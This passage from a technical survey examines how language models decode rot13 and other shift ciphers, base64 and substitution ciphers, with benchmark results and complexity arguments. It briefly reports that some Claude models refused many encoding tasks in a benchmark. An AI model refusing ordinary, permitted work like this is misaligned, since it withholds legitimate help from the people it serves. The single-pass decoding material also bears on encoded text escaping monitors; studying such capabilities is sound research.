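GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how likely the hidden message was. McCoy and colleagues prepared three versions of their sentences. The first was ordinary, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The second replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The third shuffled the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences from rot13 but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although both use the same letter substitutions.

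McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Given an input, the probability of each possible output is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well the output fits the ciphertext, and the second is how likely the output is as text. If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every sentence except the right one and the second would not matter, but the second can decide the answer when the model is unsure. Suppose "owl" fits the ciphertext nine times as well as "own", but "own" is a hundred times more likely after "a bridge of their". The model will then write "own". GPT-4 made this mistake on a sentence altered to end in "owl", and in another sentence it turned "otters" into "others".

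On rare shifts, GPT-4's output often had little to do with the ciphertext. It answered one rot10 message with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy and another with a version of the quick brown fox sentence. Correcting a rot10 answer would have taken 68 single-character changes on average, compared with 3.4 for rot13. GPT-4 could therefore read more rot13 than its 51% score suggests, because many of its wrong answers were nearly right.

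GPT-4's own difficulty ratings did not show which shifts it could read. McCoy and colleagues gave it five rot10 messages in the chat interface, and it decoded all five incorrectly. When they asked how hard each had been on a scale from 1 to 10, it answered 1 every time.

### Seven-letter words

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) used single words as test items because whole sentences vary in length and in how they split into tokens. Each word had seven letters and consisted of a three-letter token followed by a four-letter token in GPT-4's vocabulary. The researchers sorted the words into five bins by the probability that GPT-2, an older model, assigned them. The most likely bin had words such as "mariner" and "paywall", and the least likely had nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They enciphered 100 words from each bin with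 all 25 shifts, which made 12,500 test items, and compared four styles of prompt, each with one solved example.

| Prompt | What GPT-4 writes before its answer | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Zero on most shifts |
| Letter by letter | One line per letter, such as "f -> s" | 32% on average |
| Arithmetic | Each letter's number, the subtraction, and the new letter | Higher than letter by letter |
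| Numbers only | The same subtraction, on a list of numbers with no letters | Nearly perfect |

A score of 32% sounds poor, but an answer counts as correct only if all seven letters are right. If the errors are independent, the formula q^n gives the accuracy per letter:

q = 0.32^(1/7) ≈ 0.85

GPT-4 therefore got about 85% of letters right, compared with about 4% for random guessing. At that rate, it would decode a 100-letter message without error less than once in ten million attempts.

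The numbers-only version requires the same computation, but the model turns 5, 6, 13, 11 into 18, 19, 0, 24 instead of turning "fgnl" into "stay". GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on this version, so it could do the subtraction reliably, and neither depth nor arithmetic explains its errors on letters. However, with numbers the model doesn't have to work out which letters a token contains, and it can't replace the right answer with a similar familiar word. Because both difficulties disappear together, the comparison doesn't measure how much each contributes to the errors.

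GPT-4 needed to write out the decoded letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work through the letters but write an asterisk in place of each decoded one, accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt. Extra tokens without content did not help, as in the early filler-token tests in the previous section. GPT-4 did about as well when the solved example contained mistakes, whether these were random letters or a demonstration of rot14 under the name of rot13.

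### Likelihood, memory and noise

Prabhakar and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how much each of several factors changed the odds of a correct answer. The main factors in the letter-by-letter results were the likelihood of the hidden word, how often web documents mention the shift, and how far the decoder has to move along the alphabet. The likelihood of the enciphered text had no significant effect. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar patterns to GPT-4.

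A decoder can move either way along the alphabet, so the distance for a shift of k is the smaller of k and 26 − k. For rot25, moving one place forward gives the same letter as moving 25 places back. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered as it approached 25. The model wrote one line per letter whatever the shift, so the added difficulty must arise within each line. Prabhakar and colleagues interpret this as noisy reasoning, in which the model in effect counts along the alphabet and may make a mistake at each step. The same curve could also arise if the model had learned a table that was more accurate for letters close together. Under either explanation, GPT-4 lacked an exact table, which would have made all shifts equally easy.

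Some of the noise came from GPT-4 shifting letters in the wrong direction. A reader can decode rot22 by moving each letter four places forward, but GPT-4 often moved them four places back. This mistake is impossible with rot13, since moving thirteen places in either direction gives the same letter.

Accuracy jumped at rot13, although it moves letters the greatest distance. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the jump to memorisation. The best evidence for this comes from comparing GPT-4's working with its final answers. The table shows how many words out of 100 fell into each category, for the most likely and least likely bins.

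| Shift and words | Working right, answer right | Working right, answer wrong | Working wrong, answer right | Working wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot4, likely | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Rot4, unlikely | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rot13, likely | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot13, unlikely | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For likely words, GPT-4's working was right 26 times with rot4 and only 16 times with rot13, as the greater distance would suggest. But its final answer was right 53 times with rot4 and 70 times with rot13. In 55 of those 70, it gave the correct word after writing down at least one wrong letter. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for rot13 the model could also go directly from the ciphertext to the word, using associations learned in training. Rot13 is the same in both directions, which may help a little, but this cannot explain correct answers that follow incorrect working.

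The likelihood of the word seems to matter mainly at the last step, when GPT-4 puts the decoded letters together. With rot13, it decoded the letters correctly for 16 likely words and 16 unlikely ones, and with rot4 for 26 and 21. But with rot4, it gave the right word despite wrong letters for 34 likely words and only one unlikely word. It also gave the wrong word for 14 of the 21 unlikely words whose letters it had decoded correctly.

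These recoveries also mean that the 85% per-letter figure overstates the accuracy of the working itself. Getting all seven letters right for 16 words in 100 corresponds to about 77% per letter.

### Letters inside tokens

The 26-entry table works on letters, but a language model receives tokens, whose vectors do not simply list their letters. To decode a shift cipher, the model has to identify the letters in each token, shift them, and join the results into new tokens, whose boundaries may differ from those of the original tokens. Because tokens have a limited length, a larger table could do this at constant depth, so splitting text into tokens does not move the cipher into a harder circuit class. But it makes the table much harder to learn. There are 26^4 = 456,976 possible four-letter strings, and every shift changes all of them. A model that learns these entries from examples will mostly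 learn the enciphered forms of common words in common shifts.

Models can spell their tokens. In the 2023 study, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and it made one mistake. But *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that the vectors entering a model's first layer do not fully encode a token's letters, especially after the first letter. The model reconstructs the letters in its middle and later layers, which leaves fewer layers for shifting and rejoining them in the same pass. The circuit class does not capture this loss of depth. Writing the letters out avoids the problem because they then re-enter the model at the first layer.

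*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* also concludes that being able to spell a word does not carry over to unfamiliar tasks such as spelling it backwards. Two other papers found that giving models easier access to letters helps. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split the input to Llama 3.1 into single characters, without retraining the model, and reported gains of up to 14% on tasks that involve manipulating strings or understanding code. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added information about letters to the token vectors of models with 40 million to 800 million parameters, which improved their spelling and their scores on standard benchmarks.

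Evidence also suggests that tokenization matters less than people often assume. In *CharBench* (2025), a set of letter-level tasks, success at counting a letter depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and more weakly on how the word split into tokens. Tokenization also doesn't explain the gap between common and rare shifts well. GPT-4 scored 76% on rot3 and 2% on rot2, although both require a model to find the letters inside tokens.

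A model can write out a correct table for a shift and still fail to apply it. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked GPT-4o to write out the full table before giving its answer. Nearly all its tables were in a valid format, and every valid one was correct. But on texts made of real words, averaged over encoding and decoding, it got only 10% right at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9, compared with 40% and 34% when it could answer in its own way. When decoding in its own way, it wrote each letter of the message next to its replacement. With a table, it still had to split the message into letters, find the right entries and join the results, without writing down these steps.

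Musawi and Lu also found that GPT-4o got the first letter of its answer right 87% of the time for real words, the second 75% and the third 65%. If the model looked up each letter separately, it would be equally accurate at every position. They attribute the decline to how models generate text, with each choice influenced by what is likely to come next. Accuracy may also fall because letters after the first one in a token are difficult to recover. GPT-4o also wrote Python programs for the cipher. Every program gave the correct result when the researchers ran it, but the answers GPT-4o wrote alongside the code were no better than before.

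### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested it on their shift-cipher sentences. It did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still fell from 92% when the hidden sentences were most likely to 47% when they were least likely.

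With o1-preview, the effect of a shift's frequency became harder to see. The model did about as well with rot12 as with rot13 on likely sentences, although rot13 is over 100 times as common on the web. It did better with rot13 only on less likely sentences. However, it used far more hidden reasoning tokens on rot12, even when its accuracy was the same. The two shifts require equally deep circuits, so the extra reasoning was making up for having seen less rot12 in training. The improvement extended beyond shift ciphers. On the mixed cipher rules in *KOR-Bench* (2024), o1-preview scored 82.8% and GPT-4o scored 42.8%.

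Some reasoning models still had trouble with nonsense text. In Musawi and Lu's tests at a shift of 3, GPT-4o decoded all the texts made of real words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. QwQ-32B, a smaller open reasoning model, decoded none of the nonsense texts at shifts of 3, 6 or 9. It often rechecked its answer because the result was not English, and ran out of tokens before giving a final one.

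DeepSeek-R1's output included the same doubts about the one nonsense text Musawi and Lu gave it, but it decoded the text correctly. It then failed all five attempts to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, swapping two neighbouring letters in four of them and getting one letter wrong in the fifth. The researchers note that R1's final answer could be wrong even when its working was correct. This suggests that it had trouble joining letters into a word, as in GPT-4's failures on unlikely words.

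*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reused the seven-letter words, taking 25 from the most likely bin for each of the 25 shifts. With a short description of the task and an instruction to reason step by step, OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 93.6% and 98.4%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 80.0%, GPT-4o 79.5% and Llama 3.1 405B 44.2%. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 77.4%, so larger models did not always decode better.

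Better instructions also helped some models. The researchers had each model write strategies for three sample questions and turn them into general instructions. This raised Llama 3.1 405B's score to 61.4%, and the largest models improved more on less common shifts than on common ones. The researchers suggest that the instructions may have helped models wrap round correctly at the end of the alphabet. Models therefore struggled with rare shifts partly because they did not apply a method they could describe.

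At its highest setting, o3-mini made ten errors in 625 words across all 25 shifts. With so few errors, frequency can have had little effect, at least on likely words. The test left out the less likely words on which o1-preview had struggled, so it cannot show whether likelihood still has an effect. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these and probably do at least as well.

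If o3-mini's errors are independent, its score of 98.4% on seven-letter words corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per letter. At that rate, it would decode a 100-letter message perfectly about 79% of the time and a 1,000-letter message about 10% of the time. Two or three wrong letters in a thousand would rarely obscure the meaning of ordinary English, though.

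## Base64

Base64 turns computer data into text made only of letters, digits and two other characters. Web pages use it to embed images and email programs use it to send attachments, so it is very common online. GPT-4 failed to read rarely used versions of shift ciphers, but Base64 has no key and so has no such versions. Decoding it is slightly more complicated than decoding a shift cipher, because the boundaries between the encoded characters do not line up with those between the original letters.

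### From four characters to three letters

Computers store each letter of ordinary English text as a byte, which is 8 bits. Each base64 character stands for 6 bits, which have 2^6 = 64 possible values. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) defines the standard numbering, in which A to Z are 0 to 25, a to z are 26 to 51, the digits are 52 to 61, and + and / are 62 and 63. Three bytes and four base64 characters both hold 24 bits, so the encoder turns each group of three letters into four characters. To decode "TWFu", a reader first looks up each character's number and writes it in binary.

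| Character | T | W | F | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 19 | 22 | 5 | 46 |
| Six bits | 010011 | 010110 | 000101 | 101110 |

Joining the bits gives 010011010110000101101110. The reader then cuts this string into eights.

| Eight bits | 01001101 | 01100001 | 01101110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 77 | 97 | 110 |
| Letter | M | a | n |

If the last group has only one or two letters, the encoder fills the gap with = signs.

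With c1 to c4 for the numbers of the four characters and b1 to b3 for the three bytes, the same steps become

b1 = 4 × c1 + ⌊c2 / 16⌋

b2 = 16 × (c2 mod 16) + ⌊c3 / 4⌋

b3 = 64 × (c3 mod 4) + c4

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the M, this gives 4 × 19 + 1 = 77. Each letter depends on just two characters, so a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries covers each of the three places in a group, or 12,288 entries in all. A circuit can look up every letter of the message at the same time. If the input arrives one character at a time, base64 is therefore in AC0, like rot13, but with a bigger table.

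### Finding where each group starts

The tables work only if the decoder knows which characters form each group of four. A circuit that reads characters doesn't have to compute this, because character 37 always arrives on the same wires. A language model receives tokens of varying length, so it has to work out where each one falls within a group. The computation this adds can be derived from the definitions and theorems already covered, but it is not a published result.

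Number the characters from 0, and let ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and so on be the lengths of the tokens. Token k then starts at position

p_k = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_(k−1)

and the decoder needs p_k mod 4. Suppose that a model receives "dGhlIGNhdCBz", which encodes "the cat s", as the tokens "dG", "hl", "IG", "N", "hd" and "CBz". The last token starts at position 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 9, and 9 mod 4 is 1, so its C is the second character of a group.

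This is a running sum, and Chiang places adding n numbers in TC0. The remainder after dividing by 4 is the last two binary digits of the sum, so the whole decoder stays in TC0, but it is no longer in AC0. If every token had one or two characters, p_k would be odd exactly when an odd number of one-character tokens came before it, so finding even the last digit would mean computing parity, which AC0 circuits cannot do. This argument assumes that short and long tokens can come in any order, which a real tokenizer may not allow. Splitting the text into tokens therefore moves base64 decoding from AC0 to TC0 but leaves a shift cipher in the same class.

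In principle, a single transformer layer can find the position. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that one layer can compute parity if attention adds up the inputs and the feed-forward network takes the remainder after dividing by 2. A counter that goes up to 4 works in the same way. Ordinary training produced shallow solutions of this kind for many automata, but these solutions did badly on inputs longer or shorter than those in training.

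Parity is, in a sense, the most sensitive function of a string of bits, because flipping any one bit changes the answer (*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, 2026). Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that this sensitivity makes parity hard to learn. A transformer that computes such a function on long inputs must have its weights in a very steep minimum, where small changes to them cause large errors, and training has trouble finding such minima and staying in them. Writing out intermediate steps makes the minimum much less steep, according to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025). Tracking the position in a base64 string is sensitive in the same way, since misjudging the length of one token by one character shifts everything after it.

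At least one real model keeps a running sum of token lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. Several attention heads together estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They roughly multiply the number of tokens by an average length of four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter. Simple classifiers trained to read the count from the model's vectors after an early layer were typically off by about 5 characters. Later layers may sharpen the estimate. A rough count is good enough for most line breaks but would be useless for base64, because an error of a single character puts the decoder in the wrong place in the group.

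Precise counts may also be harder to build when they depend on many tokens. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar counts in three smaller open models. The counts were clean for quantities that a model can get from a single token, and less orderly for quantities it has to gather from several positions.

But a model reading English may not need to count to find where each four-character group begins. The bytes for lowercase letters all begin with 011, and a space is 00100000. The first character of each group encodes the first six bits of a byte, so in lowercase text without punctuation it can only be I, Y, Z, a, b, c, d or e. In "dGhlIGNhdCBzYXQgb24gdGhlIG1hdA==", the base64 for "the cat sat on the mat", those eight characters appear only at the start of a group. A few neighbouring characters are therefore enough to locate the groups,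 which takes no more depth for a long message than for a short one. Random data gives weaker clues or none.

Line breaks can also help. Josefsson notes that two email standards limit base64 lines to 76 and 64 characters. Both numbers are multiples of four, so a new group starts after each full line, and a model would have to count only from the last line break.

### Accuracy without reasoning or tools

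The most detailed measurements come from *Base64Bench* (October 2025), which tested models on 1,700 generated strings, 50 of each of 34 kinds. They ranged from common words, web addresses and error messages to random identifiers and keys thousands of characters long. Each model had to encode every string into base64 and decode every string from it, which made 3,400 tests. The models had no tools and wrote only the answer, without reasoning. GPT-5 was a partial exception because OpenAI's API does not let users turn its reasoning off completely, but *Base64Bench* reports no reasoning tokens at the minimal setting.

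The score was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, adjusted for length. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 1, meaning they were perfect, and the percentage that scored at least 0.95, with encoding and decoding combined.

| Model | Perfect | At least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.9% | 91.6% |
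| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 65.8% | not given |

The author left out three newer or larger Claude models because they refused too many of the tasks or set off output filters, so the reported scores were probably not the best possible at the time. Most models decoded better than they encoded.

The second column gives some evidence about alignment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made at least one mistake in 24.1% of its answers, but about two thirds of those still scored 0.95 or more. A model that loses its place in the groups writes nonsense from then on, which lowers the score sharply unless it happens near the end. Most of Sonnet's flawed answers must therefore have had only a few isolated wrong characters. Transcription may make it easier to keep the place, because the text written so far shows how much of the message the model has decoded. After 30 letters, for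 instance, the next one must start a new group.

On random strings of about 130 characters, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded 58% perfectly and encoded 42% perfectly. If errors are independent, the accuracy per character in decoding was

q = 0.58^(1/130) ≈ 0.996

or about one mistake in every 240 characters. With 50 strings of this kind, 58% is only 29 successes, so the estimate is rough.

The same rate explains most of the failures on very long strings. It predicts perfect answers for about 3.5% of strings of 800 characters and fewer than one in a thousand strings of 1,700. No model correctly encoded any of the random strings of 1,700 or 3,200 characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded one string of about 800 characters, and it was the only model to decode any random strings of that length or more, including one private key of about 1,700 characters. Decoding the private key was better than the rate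 predicts, perhaps because errors cluster in some strings. The failures don't show that the model ran out of depth, since an accumulation of small errors would produce much the same result.

Models have improved since then. In a control test with three 2026 models, *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) found that Claude recovered 86 of 87 base64 messages, while GPT and Gemini recovered all 87. All three models can therefore read base64, but the scores do not show whether they transcribed the messages directly or decoded them in written steps.

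### A learned rule or remembered fragments

A model could get some of these results by remembering pieces of base64 from its training data. Hartmann (2024), in *LLMs Understand Base64*, explains the ability by noting that web pages contain so much base64 that learning it helps a model predict the next piece of text. Common words would be the easiest to remember, but the model would need to know three versions of each. For example, "the" is "dGhl" at the start of a group, "IHRoZQ==" with one space in front, and "ICB0aGU=" with two.

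Random strings are a better test, because no model can have seen them before. A string of 130 characters has about 43 groups of three. To get all of them right 58% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have decoded almost 99% of groups correctly. If the strings use an alphabet of 64 characters, there are 64³ = 262,144 possible groups, and the model must have been able to decode nearly all of them, which remembered words and phrases cannot explain.

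The model could still have learned a large table of short fragments instead of the arithmetic on bits. A model with billions of parameters can store 262,144 entries. The difference hardly matters for predicting what the model can read, because a table that covers every group decodes any message. The scores are not enough to tell which method the model uses. That would require examining the model's internals, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks.

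Smaller models seem to depend more on memory. In Base64Bench, nearly all models could encode common words and technical text such as shell commands, and even Llama 3.1 8B managed some common words. But the small models mostly failed on random strings, while larger ones could encode them up to moderate lengths. Base64Bench concludes that small models rely mainly on memorisation and that large ones have learned at least part of an algorithm.

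The evidence for the large models is strong, but the small models' results may have an explanation other than memorisation. Common words are shorter than many of the random strings. A model that had learned the general rule but got only 95% of characters right would decode a 10-letter word about 60% of the time, a 36-character identifier 16% of the time and a 130-character string about once in 800 attempts, so it would appear to have memorised the words. Real words are also easier because a model can replace an unlikely result with a likely one, as with rot13, and because lowercase text contains clues about where groups begin. Testing words and random strings of the same length would remove the effect of length, but not these other two advantages.

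It would also be useful to compare base64 with base32, a less common encoding that Josefsson describes in the same document. Base32 turns five bytes into eight characters of 5 bits each, so each byte depends on two or three characters. Decoding it takes nearly the same circuit as decoding base64, so a model that had learned to rearrange bits in general should manage both. If a model read base64 well and base32 badly on similar text, without writing out steps, the likely reason would be that it had seen base64 more often, as with GPT-4's gap between rot3 and rot2.

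### Testing a single pass

Base64Bench measures transcription, so it does not show whether a model can read base64 in a single pass.

In Nicholas Carlini's *base64 qanda*, the model is given a base64 question about the year after George Washington was born and must reply with only the answer, also in base64. The correct reply is "MTczMw==", which decodes to 1733. With reasoning switched off, the model has to read the question, remember the year 1732, add one and encode the result. It must do most of this before it writes anything, because the first four characters of the reply already encode "173". A correct answer would be impressive, but a wrong one could come from a failure at any of these stages.

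To test reading alone, a prompt could ask in plain English which animal a message mentions, then give the message "dGhlIHlhayBzYXQgb24gdGhlIG1hdA==" and require a one-word answer. The message decodes to "the yak sat on the mat", and the model has to get the answer right from its first token. Using many different animals would make a correct guess unlikely, and asking the same questions about unencoded messages would show how many errors have nothing to do with base64. Adding one or two spaces to the start of the message before encoding it would change the base64 form of every word and test whether the model depends on a particular alignment. Longer messages with the animal near the end would test whether the model can keep track of the groups.

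Base64 decoding is in TC0, so the theorems do not rule out passing such a test. But after decoding the message, the model needs enough layers left to understand the sentence and pick out the animal. In transcription, it can write "yak" without using the word's meaning, so high scores on Base64Bench do not guarantee that a model would pass.

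## Substitution ciphers learned from examples

A substitution cipher replaces each letter according to a table. If the table has q for t, m for h and x for e, "the" becomes "qmx". Shift ciphers are a special case in which a single number determines the whole table. In general the table can put the 26 letters in any order, and the table itself is the key. The number of possible keys is

26! = 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 ≈ 4 × 10^26

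GPT-4 could learn rot13 because people use it online. But a substitution cipher on the 26-letter alphabet has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, and no training data could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. For nearly all keys, a model has to get the substitution table from the prompt.

The prompt may state the substitution table, so that the model only has to apply it. It may give pairs of plain and encoded text, from which the model has to learn the table. Or it may contain only encoded text, so that the model has to break the cipher, as people do with newspaper cryptograms. All three tasks end with the same simple substitution, but they differ greatly in how hard it is to find the table.

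### Applying a table and learning it from pairs

When the prompt includes the substitution table, attention can look up each letter. Suppose the table reads "q t, m h, x e". In one layer, attention passes information from each letter to the next, so the vector for t records that q came before it. In a later layer, an encoded q in the message has a high attention score with the t that follows q in the table. That position gets nearly all the attention weight, so the weighted average is almost exactly the vector for t. The model can do this for every letter in parallel, so a longer message needs no more layers. The plain letter is t if some table entry pairs the encoded letter with t. A circuit can check all entries at once, so applying a table is in AC0.

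In practice, a language model also has to identify the letters inside its tokens. In Musawi and Lu's tests, GPT-4o often failed to apply even a correct substitution table.

Learning from pairs uses the same lookup if the plain and encoded letters line up, because every pair is an entry in the table. What limits the model is which letters the examples cover. The sentence "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has 35 letters and reveals the whole key. With random letters, the chance that n pairs include a particular letter is

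1 − (25/26)^n

which is 64% for 26 pairs and reaches 99% only at about 118. In ordinary English, the common letters turn up almost at once, but z makes up less than one letter in a thousand. More computation cannot supply a missing entry. It can only narrow the choice, since an unseen symbol must stand for a letter that no other symbol has taken, or guess the letter from the rest of the word.

In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on this task from scratch. It had 12 layers, 9.5 million parameters and a 26-letter vocabulary. Each prompt used a new random key and alternated between encoded and plain letters from web text with the spaces removed. The network had to decode the last encoded letter in a single forward pass.

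They compared the transformer with two simple programs. One looked up the encoded letter among the pairs so far and gave no answer if it wasn't there. The other did the same, but answered with the most common English letter not yet used when the encoded letter was missing. The transformer's accuracy rose with the number of pairs at about the same rate as the programs' accuracy and was slightly higher than both. On random letters, the transformer's accuracy stayed close to that of the two programs, but it needed more pairs to reach the same accuracy as on English.

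Korrapati and colleagues conclude that the network learned a general method of decryption, but a lookup combined with good guesses at letters the examples don't cover would explain all of these results. That is still enough to read a cipher with a new key in a single pass, at least for a network that has trained on nothing else and sees one letter per token.

### How much ciphertext determines the key

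A very short ciphertext does not contain enough information to identify the message, no matter how much computation is available. The ciphertext "xqz" could stand for "owl", "cat" or any other word with three different letters. A computer that tried every key would find all of these words and could rank them only by how common they are.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out roughly how much text is enough. Choosing one key out of 26! takes

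log2(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits

A letter chosen at random from 26 carries log2(26) ≈ 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5, because the surrounding text makes it partly predictable. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English. It means that only about one in 2^(3.2n) strings of n letters is readable English. If the wrong keys turn the ciphertext into more or less random strings, the number of keys that produce readable text is about

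2^(88.4 − 3.2n)

This falls to 1 when n = 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. Shannon called this length the unicity distance.

The formula is rough for short messages. At 20 letters it gives about 22 million keys that produce readable text, but many of them produce the same text because they differ only in letters the message doesn't use. The threshold is still about right in practice. A cryptogram of 30 letters nearly always has one solution, while one of 20 letters usually has several. Outside information, such as the topic of the message or the positions of the spaces, lowers the threshold, but a longer chain of thought doesn't.

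### Why codebreaking is a search

A ciphertext longer than 28 letters usually has a unique solution, but the model still has to find it. The natural approach is to look for the key that turns the ciphertext into the most likely text. Nuhn and Ney (2013) proved in *Decipherment Complexity in 1:1 Substitution Ciphers* that the difficulty of this search depends on how likelihood is measured.

If the measure uses only the frequency of single letters, sorting the symbols and letters by frequency is enough to find the best key. The most common symbol in the ciphertext is matched with the most common letter of English, the second with the second, and so on. This takes little computation but often gives the wrong key, since the letter counts in a short message rarely follow the average order for English.

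A better measure uses pairs of letters, such as the fact that h often follows t. Let N(a, b) be the number of times that symbol b follows symbol a in the ciphertext. The score of a key is then

Σ N(a, b) × log P(key(b) | key(a))

where the sum runs over all pairs of symbols and P is the probability that one English letter follows another. Now the letters depend on each other. Whether q should stand for t depends on what m stands for, which depends on the symbols next to m. Nuhn and Ney proved that finding the best key is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P equals NP. The famous travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a special case. The letters are the cities, the pair probabilities give the distances, and each symbol occurs in the ciphertext once.

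The theorem shows that codebreaking is NP-hard when the alphabet can grow without limit. Even a transformer with polynomially many written steps can only solve problems in P, so it could not solve this version of the task unless P = NP. English has 26 letters, though, and a fixed alphabet has a fixed number of keys. A circuit could therefore count the letter pairs, score every key at the same time and pick the best. Its depth would be constant and its size polynomial in the length of the message, which puts the task in TC0. That conclusion follows from the definitions and isn't a published result. The circuit would be useless in practice, because it would contain about 4 × 10^26 copies of the part that scores a key. Since the task is NP-hard or in TC0 depending on whether the alphabet can grow, the circuit classes are almost no help in predicting what real models can do here.

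The theorem also concerns the worst case. Ravi and Knight (2008), in *Attacking Decipherment Problems Optimally with Low-Order N-gram Models*, solved substitution ciphers with integer programming, a method guaranteed to find the best key. People solve cryptograms with far less effort. They guess that the most common symbol is e, look for "the", fill in those letters everywhere and revise any guess that produces nonsense. Each guess builds on earlier ones, so one might reasonably expect a transformer to need written steps to do the same.

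### Transformers trained to break ciphers

A transformer trained for the task can solve substitution ciphers without the key. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) built a transformer with 12 layers and 85 million parameters that solves cryptograms in one forward pass. They trained it on about half a million English quotations, each enciphered with a random key. At test time it received only the ciphertext, though with spaces and punctuation left in place. Before answering, the network averages its vectors for all occurrences of each symbol, so that a symbol always decodes to the same letter.

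On texts under 30 characters, the network often made five or more errors, as expected from the unicity distance. By about 75 characters, more than 90% of its solutions had at most one wrong letter, and by about 150 characters, about 95% were perfect. The average error rate was 1.09% of characters for texts under 128 characters and 0.06% for longer ones. These rates count spaces and punctuation, which the cipher leaves unchanged, so the error rate for letters alone is somewhat higher.

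Shen and Smith found that training on just 1,500 different keys was enough for the network to solve ciphers with new keys almost perfectly, but 1,000 keys were not enough. With fewer keys, the network fitted its training examples faster but did not generalise, probably because it was memorising the keys.

To see how the network reaches a solution, they applied its final decoding step to the vectors after each layer. In one example, from a variant that can only produce one-to-one keys, the quotation "It takes no imagination to live within your means" came out as "IT TAMEY NO ICARINATION TO WIVE SITKIN GOUL CEANY" after layer 8 and was correct by the last layer. Across the test set, the early layers mostly got the letter frequencies right, and the later ones built up correct words. This resembles how people solve cryptograms, except that each layer revises all the letters at once. A dozen rounds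 of revision, all within a single pass, seem to be enough for typical English.

Versions with 2 to 8 layers levelled off at higher error rates than the 12-layer version, but the 24-layer version did no better than the 12-layer one. The larger versions were also wider, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of size.

A network can also learn codebreaking without being trained to decode. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with 150 million parameters to predict the next character of ordinary text, but gave every character a new random vector in each passage. The network therefore couldn't learn a fixed meaning for any character and had to work out the meanings from the pattern of repetitions, as with an unknown substitution cipher. At the start of a passage it predicted far worse than a normal model, but after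 about 500 characters it had nearly caught up. Its perplexity, roughly the number of characters it was still choosing between, was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the normal model.

The researchers then trained a small second network to read the plain letter from the first network's final vectors. Taking a majority vote for each symbol over the last 100 characters of a 512-character text recovered the key with 99.6% precision.

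Huang and colleagues also proved how much text such a model needs in principle. For a vocabulary of d symbols, the best possible model of this kind comes within an average distance ε of the true next-symbol probabilities once the text has about

d / ε^4

symbols, ignoring logarithmic factors. The required length grows almost in proportion to the number of symbols. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in place of about 130 characters, their network caught up much more slowly, since most tokens appeared once or not at all in 512 positions. A cipher that swaps whole tokens is therefore much harder to break from a short prompt than one that swaps letters.

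### Ordinary language models in a single pass

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary language models with such a token cipher. ICL stands for in-context learning, which means learning a task from examples in the prompt. They replaced each token in a chosen share of the model's vocabulary with another token of similar frequency, using the same replacement every time. The film-review fragment "been sent back to the tailor for some major alterations", labelled "negative", became "been sc Mil Swift the Inch for pen Venezuela Moody". The prompt contained enciphered texts with their correct labels, followed by one without a label, and gave no instructions or plain text.

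For comparison, they made an irreversible version that enciphered the same tokens but replaced each occurrence with a newly chosen random token. The unchanged words were the same in both versions, so any difference in accuracy must come from the consistency of the replacements.

The test used four datasets. The task in SST-2 and a set of Amazon reviews is to classify a text as positive or negative. In HellaSwag, it is to choose which of four endings fits a description, and in WinoGrande, which of two nouns fills a gap. The table shows accuracy in per cent with 20 examples, first for the irreversible cipher and then for the reversible one. Random guessing would give 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on the others.

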